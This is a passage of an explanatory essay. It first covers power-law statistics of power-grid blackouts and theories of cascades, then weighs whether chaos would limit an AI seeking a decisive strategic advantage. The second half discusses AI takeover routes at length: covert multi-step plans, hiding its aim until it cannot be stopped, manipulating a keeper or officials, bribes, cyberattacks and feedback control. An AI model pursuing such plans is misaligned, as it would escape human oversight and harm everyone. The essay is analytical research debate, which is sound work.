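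p(x) ∝ x^(−a)

*Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) gives a range of 1.3 to 2.0 for the exponent a when outages are measured by the energy that consumers went without. It also cites values of about 1.6 for Sweden and 1.7 for Europe.

The probability of a blackout larger than x is proportional to x^(−(a−1)). With a = 1.7, blackouts of at least twice a given size are therefore 2^(−0.7), or 62%, as frequent as those of at least that size. With a = 1.3 the share is 81%, and with a = 2 it is 50%. For a country that has one blackout a year above a certain size, the table compares the average wait for larger ones if a = 1.7 with the wait under an exponential distribution that gives the same wait for blackouts twice that size.

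| Size compared with the yearly blackout | Wait with a power law | Wait with an exponential distribution |
|---|---|---|
| at least 2 times | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| at least 10 times | 5 years | 79 years |
| at least 100 times | 25 years | about 10²¹ years |

Past averages tend to understate the risk because rare, huge blackouts account for much of the total damage. In this example, there is a 37% chance that 25 years will pass without a blackout at least 100 times the yearly size. Blackouts in such a record would average about 7 times the yearly size, while the true average is about 16 times if blackouts can reach 1,000 times the yearly size. For a power law with an exponent of 2 or less, the average keeps rising with the size of the largest possible blackout, and only the finite size of the grid limits it.

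### How strong the evidence for a power law is

Many distributions look like a power law on a graph. In 2009 Clauset, Shalizi and Newman published a stricter test. It uses only the n values above some minimum x_min and estimates the exponent as

a = 1 + n/Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min)

A computer then generates many artificial records from the fitted power law and counts how often they fit it worse than the real data do. Finally, it compares the power law with other distributions.

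A statistical test of 211 US blackouts, measured by the number of customers affected, found a power law plausible, with an exponent of about 2.3, but only for the largest 60 or so. The test could not distinguish the power law from a log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster. With an exponent of 2.3, blackouts of at least twice a given size would be 41% as frequent as blackouts of at least that size, and the average blackout size would be finite even if the grid had no size limit. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) likewise found a power law plausible for large failures but not for the whole record. The evidence for a heavy tail is therefore good, but forecasts of blackouts much larger than any on record are unreliable.

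### Why large blackouts are so common

Carreras, Dobson, Newman and their colleagues suggest that power grids drift towards a critical point. Suppose each failure causes s further failures on average. If s is below 1, a cascade involves 1/(1 − s) failures on average, which is 2 when s is 0.5 and 100 when s is 0.99. At the critical point, s = 1, cascade sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5. As demand grows, spare capacity shrinks and s rises. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the parts that failed, which lowers s until growing demand raises it again. This process is called self-organised criticality. In simulations of it, some measures that prevented small blackouts made large ones more frequent.

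Jean Carlson and John Doyle proposed in 1999 that heavy tails can result from good design. Suppose engineers divide a fixed budget among possible faults, and the damage from each fault is inversely proportional to the money spent on it. Total expected damage is lowest when spending is proportional to the square root of each fault's probability. A fault that is 100 times rarer then receives a tenth of the money and does ten times the damage. The system withstands the faults its designers expected but is vulnerable to others. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions* suggests that this theory may explain the durations of outages better than criticality does.

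In a third explanation, the tail comes from the sizes of cities. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, modelled cascades that split a grid into islands. The number of people affected depended mainly on the largest city in the island that lost power. City sizes follow a power law, and in US data the exponent is close to that for the number of customers affected by blackouts. Clauset and colleagues had also found exponents of about 2.4 for cities and 2.3 for blackouts. The simplest critical cascade gives an exponent of 1.5, which fits the data on lost energy better than the data on customers.

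More than one of these explanations may be right, but they make different predictions that researchers could test. If city sizes are responsible, the number of customers who lose power should have a heavy tail even when the number of failed lines does not, and the exponent should differ between countries whose city sizes follow different patterns. If grids are near a critical point, the average cascade should grow sharply with a small rise in demand. If optimisation is the cause, the largest blackouts should mostly start with faults that designers had thought unlikely. The Iberian blackout fits the last prediction, because engineers had designed the emergency plans mainly for falling frequency, but the 2003 blackout began with an ordinary fault, contact between lines and trees.

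### Whether a cascade is chaos

A cascade is a threshold instability, not chaos, since it ends when the remaining parts can carry the load or when nothing is left to fail. In the four-line example, an error of 1 MW makes no difference at a load of 250 MW but determines the outcome at 300 MW. A large cascade crosses many such thresholds in quick succession, so its extent can depend on small details even if the grid is not chaotic. Mathematicians have found chaos in simplified models of a few linked generators, but both investigations explained the blackout without it.

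The number of possible combinations of failures is a bigger obstacle to prediction. A grid with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs of failures and 170 billion triples. A computer that checked one case per second would need about a year and a half for the pairs and more than 5,000 years for the triples. Engineers therefore check the combinations that seem most likely or most dangerous, and keep a safety margin for the rest.

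The frequency of large blackouts is easier to estimate than their timing. Keith Bell, an engineer quoted by UKERC, estimates that one or two major outages occur somewhere in the world each year. But such estimates apply to the future only if grids behave as they have in the past, and grids are changing quickly. According to Bialek, engineers agreed around 2010 that wind and solar power could not exceed about 20–25% of supply without serious problems, whereas the limit in Ireland is now 80%. Wind and solar plants connect to the grid through electronic inverters, whose behaviour depends on software, and engineers do not yet fully understand how thousands of them interact.

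## Whether a decisive strategic advantage would depend on chaotic systems

Some people fear that an advanced AI could outplan everyone else and take control of the world. Others reply that such a plan would depend on chaotic systems, which no intelligence can forecast far ahead. Both sides accept that chaos limits forecasts, but they disagree about how often a plan for gaining power would need a long-range forecast of a chaotic system.

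### A lead large enough to rule the world

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder than threatening destruction, because the winner may have to withstand every existing or future attack. An AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself would not have had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

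Nobody knows how large a lead a decisive strategic advantage would require. Participants in the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant objected that a smaller gain would be enough if the team controlled something crucial, such as the main armies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest share of world output. He thought a decisive lead was plausible mainly if capabilities jumped quickly and surprised the world.

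Prediction matters because an actor weaker than its combined rivals can't overpower them. It has to choose actions whose effects it can foresee, including how others will respond, and it may have to hide its aim until nobody can stop it.

### The pinball argument

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts argued in detail that chaos limits what any intelligence can do. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger 2023) illustrates the argument with a simplified game in which a ball bounces without friction among three round disks.

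If the ball arrives slightly to one side of its expected path, it hits a part of the disk that faces a slightly different way. The rebound doubles this difference in angle, and the two paths spread apart until they reach the next disk. For disks of radius R that are at least a distance L apart, an initial error d₀ grows after N bounces to at least

(2L/R)ᴺ d₀

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold at each bounce. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the width of an atom, reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball expected to hit the middle of the next disk may miss it.

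A player who knows the ball's position to a hundredth of a millimetre can forecast about five bounces. Knowing it to atomic precision, which is 100,000 times better, adds only about seven more. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, infer that some skills have a low ceiling that even unlimited intelligence cannot raise. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and computers play chess far better than people, but nobody can plan a pinball shot that depends on more than a few bounces.

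AI Impacts applies this to long covert plans. In one story, an AI says something to its keeper that slightly changes the keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events, too complicated for people to understand, that ends with tiny factories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous because some event in the chain will depend on a chaotic system. But it also says that few people's worries are based on this story, and that it had found no written example.

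Heninger and Johnson also expect manipulation to be harder than many people assume. An AI might simulate someone's brain, test many messages on the simulation and send the one that works best. AI Impacts argues that where the brain is chaotic, the simulation would stop matching it within about a second. Researchers haven't settled how much of the brain's activity is chaotic, and an AI might still predict how likely each response is.

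Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepted a similar limit in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, only slightly further ahead than people and computers can now. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive summary of his argument, lists this kind of complexity as one of five limits, along with the time experiments take, the need for new data, human resistance and the laws of physics. Amodei still expected AI to achieve decades of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, so a person can accept this limit and still expect AI to be powerful.

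### Whether intelligence helps less with long-term plans

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that superior intelligence gives little advantage in long-term strategy. They compare it to weather forecasting, where detailed simulations beat simple methods for some days ahead, but beyond that no method beats a rule of thumb that takes little skill to use. They expect company strategy and politics to work in much the same way. If so, an AI engineer might be far better than a human one, but an AI chief executive would have little advantage over a human executive with AI advisers.

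Barak and Edelman conclude that a scheming AI would compete with people who use other AI systems for short-term tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software before an attacker does.

One argument that long-range decisions need less intelligence uses test scores from the Swedish army as evidence. Male doctors scored on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, lawyers and judges 0.9, and mayors, whose decisions reach further ahead, only 0.6. But the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85, almost as high as the lawyers and judges and about twice as far above the mean as the heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees. If long-range decisions needed less intelligence, one would expect the larger companies to have the lower-scoring heads.

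AI Impacts also suggests that companies may accept somewhat less intelligence in return for other qualities, such as charisma, which could explain the scores. It adds that finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system can take great skill. It agrees that extra intelligence may help less when a system is chaotic, but doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligent AI.

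Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term planning is hard to teach by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of 100-step attempts avoid all dead ends, but only about 0.004% of 1,000-step attempts do, so the system almost never receives a reward to learn from. This obstacle can arise without chaos, and developers can reduce it by rewarding intermediate steps. Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022, when reinforcement learning had seen little success outside games. Developers have since used it to train systems that can work on programming tasks for hours.

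### Players who avoid the chaos

Heninger notes that expert pinball players score mostly where the ball's motion is predictable, by catching the ball with a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. Critics reply that he has given up his main claim. He writes that nobody can plan a consistently successful strategy without being able to predict what will happen, but these players succeed consistently although they can't forecast the twelfth bounce. His calculation limits forecasts of the ball's motion but doesn't establish a maximum score.

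The critics are right that pinball players can succeed despite chaos, but the machine's flippers and ramps give those players a predictable route to the goal. Planners elsewhere also need such a route, and the players' success doesn't show that one exists. Outside a game, planners may be able to build one, just as a pinball player who could ignore the rules might fit a magnet under the table and drag the ball where they want it.

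AI Impacts accepts much of this. It says people can sometimes remove chaos from a system, make it irrelevant or choose which chaotic pattern occurs, so not every chaotic system is truly unpredictable. The remaining disagreement is about particular goals.

### When feedback can replace a forecast

Critics also point out that a planner who can react quickly doesn't need to predict far ahead. Suppose a camera measures the pinball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and a magnet can nudge the ball. If the camera measures after every bounce, the error grows to about half a millimetre before the next correction, and a weak magnet is enough. If it measures only after every third bounce, the error reaches more than a centimetre. After six bounces the formula gives 1.6 metres, which means the ball could be anywhere. A ball moving at one metre per second between disks 5 cm apart bounces about 20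 times a second, so the system has about a twentieth of a second to measure, calculate and push.

Speed can make prediction unnecessary. A robot hand from Masatoshi Ishikawa's laboratory at the University of Tokyo wins every round of rock-paper-scissors without predicting what its opponent will choose. It uses a fast camera to recognise the shape of the person's hand as it forms, and responds within milliseconds. Controllers hold a drifting tokamak plasma in place in a similar way. In another case, SciTechDaily reports that researchers used a machine-learned model of a chaotic electronic circuit to predict and control the real one.

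Feedback correction needs access to the system as well as speed and strong enough pushes. As AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) explains, the controller must be able to send the system the same kind of signal as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies. Weather satellites provide plenty of measurements, but nobody has machines that could steer a storm reliably. An AI that has no access to a rival's private meetings can't correct the decisions made there, however fast it thinks. Control is harder still if the plan must stay secret, since anyone who notices a measurement or a push may discover it.

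AI Impacts applies the same conditions to people. If chaos in the brain amplifies disturbances as small as those of single atoms, a controller would have to make corrections at that scale inside the skull. This is a good argument against complete control of a brain, but a manipulator rarely needs complete control. Someone who wants a signature can watch how the other person reacts and try a different argument, without knowing which neuron will fire next.

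### Whether the argument would rule out human success

Another reply is that if chaos were common and plans failed wherever it occurred, people could not have built cities or landed on the Moon. They did both, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong or have many exceptions.

The reply refutes the claim that chaos makes ambitious plans impossible. Heninger and Johnson make the weaker claim that some skills have ceilings, and they say there are undoubtedly many tasks at which an AI could far surpass people. To use their claim as an argument against a decisive strategic advantage, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. That would imply that human science and technology are almost finished, which few people believe.

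However, the reply doesn't show how much is left to discover, or that those discoveries would let one actor dominate the others. Most human achievements took many people a long time, with frequent failures and no need for secrecy. An AI that had to succeed quickly and unnoticed would have a harder task.

An AI might not have to forecast better than people to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it could match a million skilled workers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, it would be powerful even if it could not forecast events one day further ahead than people can. It could also choose plans that did not rely on unpredictable events.

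### A plan with ten steps

The value of correcting mistakes is easy to calculate. Suppose that a plan has ten steps, that each succeeds 90% of the time, and that the results are independent. If the planner has to fix every step in advance and never looks at the results, the whole plan succeeds with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

If the planner can see each failure and retry that step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time. The plan then succeeds with probability

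0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

With 50 steps, the blind plan works about 0.5% of the time and the corrected one about 61%, even though the planner is no better at forecasting.

This improvement depends on failures being visible and harmless. If half of them go unnoticed or lead someone to stop the plan, each step succeeds 94.5% of the time and the ten-step plan 57%. A secret takeover would probably contain many such steps. For example, a planner may not be able to retry a bribe once the official has reported it. A planner might instead pursue several plans at once. Three independent blind plans would give a 72% chance that at least one works, but a failure in one may expose the others.

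### Which systems a plan would pass through

Chaos affects the capabilities usually named in discussions of AI takeover very differently, and cyberattacks depend on it least. Digital circuits restore their signals at every gate, so a program behaves the same way each time it receives exactly the same input. An attacker who has a copy of the target's software can therefore rehearse an attack on it many times. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that the strongest models completed long simulated attacks on company networks in some attempts. Such simulations are usually easier than real attacks because they lack alert defenders. Attacks usually fail because of a missing password, an unexpected setting or a mistake by the model, none of which involves chaos.

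Research and manufacturing involve molecules, turbulent fluids, flames and crystals. Many of these are chaotic in detail, but engineers mostly need averages and safety margins, and they test what they cannot calculate. An AI could propose better designs and waste fewer tests. It would still have to wait for an engine to run or a crystal to form, so the time experiments take would probably limit it more than chaos would.

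Cells restore many of their own states, which makes them easier to predict and harder to change. Laboratory work also demands practical skill. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues reported in 2026, beginners attempted a series of biology procedures. Those who could use AI models from mid-2025 did not complete the core procedures significantly more often than those who had only the internet. Newer models might help more, and the same models might help experienced biologists more. Trained biologists carry out such procedures routinely, so the result doesn't point to chaos.

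Persuasion acts on human brains, but a campaign only needs to shift the average response. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI systems were more persuasive than human experts, including champion debaters, and the systems didn't need to forecast anyone's exact thoughts. The ceiling that Heninger and Johnson describe matters more to a plan that needs one particular minister to agree on one particular day. If that minister has a 30% chance of agreeing, the plan will probably fail, but if any one of ten such ministers would do, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 97%. Elections also have thresholds, so a campaign may reliably move a million votes without anyone knowing whether that will be enough to win a close race.

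Markets are hard to predict because traders remove the patterns they find. An AI that needed money could sell software or services, which requires much less forecasting than trading.

War involves all of these systems, as well as an enemy who hides, deceives and adapts. The outcome of one battle may depend on an accident. Commanders can forecast the supply of weapons, fuel and trained people more reliably, and a side with a large enough lead in these can survive several lost battles.

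Forecasting tournaments test prediction more directly, by asking about future events in politics, economics and other fields. By 2026 AI systems had placed near the top of some tournaments that were open to people. If the best people and the best AI systems eventually reach similar scores, both could be close to the limit of what can be predicted, or they might lack the same information. A win for AI would not show that the events were free of chaos, since an entrant can win by giving slightly more accurate probabilities than the others.

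### An advantage over rivals

According to an EA Forum post, the advantage Bostrom described is relative. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An actor therefore needs enough superiority over its rivals, who face the same chaotic systems, rather than perfect forecasts.

Chaos can narrow one side's lead in forecasting. If one side measures a chaotic system a thousand times more accurately than the other, its forecasts stay useful for about seven Lyapunov times longer, or about four more bounces in Heninger's pinball game. For events much further ahead, neither side can do better than the long-run odds, as Barak and Edelman argue.

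Chaos may not reduce a lead that doesn't depend on forecasts. If one country has ten times as many factories as another, uncertainty about next month's weather does little to close the gap. The weaker side can make itself unpredictable, for example by tossing coins, but this helps only in some contests. Random choices in rock-paper-scissors break even on average against any opponent who can't predict them, but a chess player who moves at random loses quickly.

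Chaos can also widen a lead by giving an advantage to whoever reacts faster. If one side measures and corrects a system every Lyapunov time and its rival does so every five, the faster side's errors grow 2.7-fold between corrections and the slower side's grow about 150-fold. An AI that thinks much faster than people could have this advantage wherever it had sensors and the machinery to act on its decisions.

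Small advantages can also add up. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which answers a related argument about the limits of computation, says that a slight lead in intelligence may bring disproportionate returns. For example, a player who wins 55% of independent rounds wins a match of 101 rounds about 84% of the time. For an advantage to add up this way, there must be many rounds, and losing one must not eliminate the player.

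The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru show how a side with a lead can win without long forecasts. A participant in Grace's reading group offered them as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, because a few hundred men twice defeated an empire of millions. Others objected that the Spaniards had many local allies and had brought diseases by accident. Hernán Cortés could not have planned the smallpox epidemic that struck the Aztec capital in 1520, but he exploited it. He might have lost if the disease had spread differently, so his success is weak evidence that such a lead is reliable.
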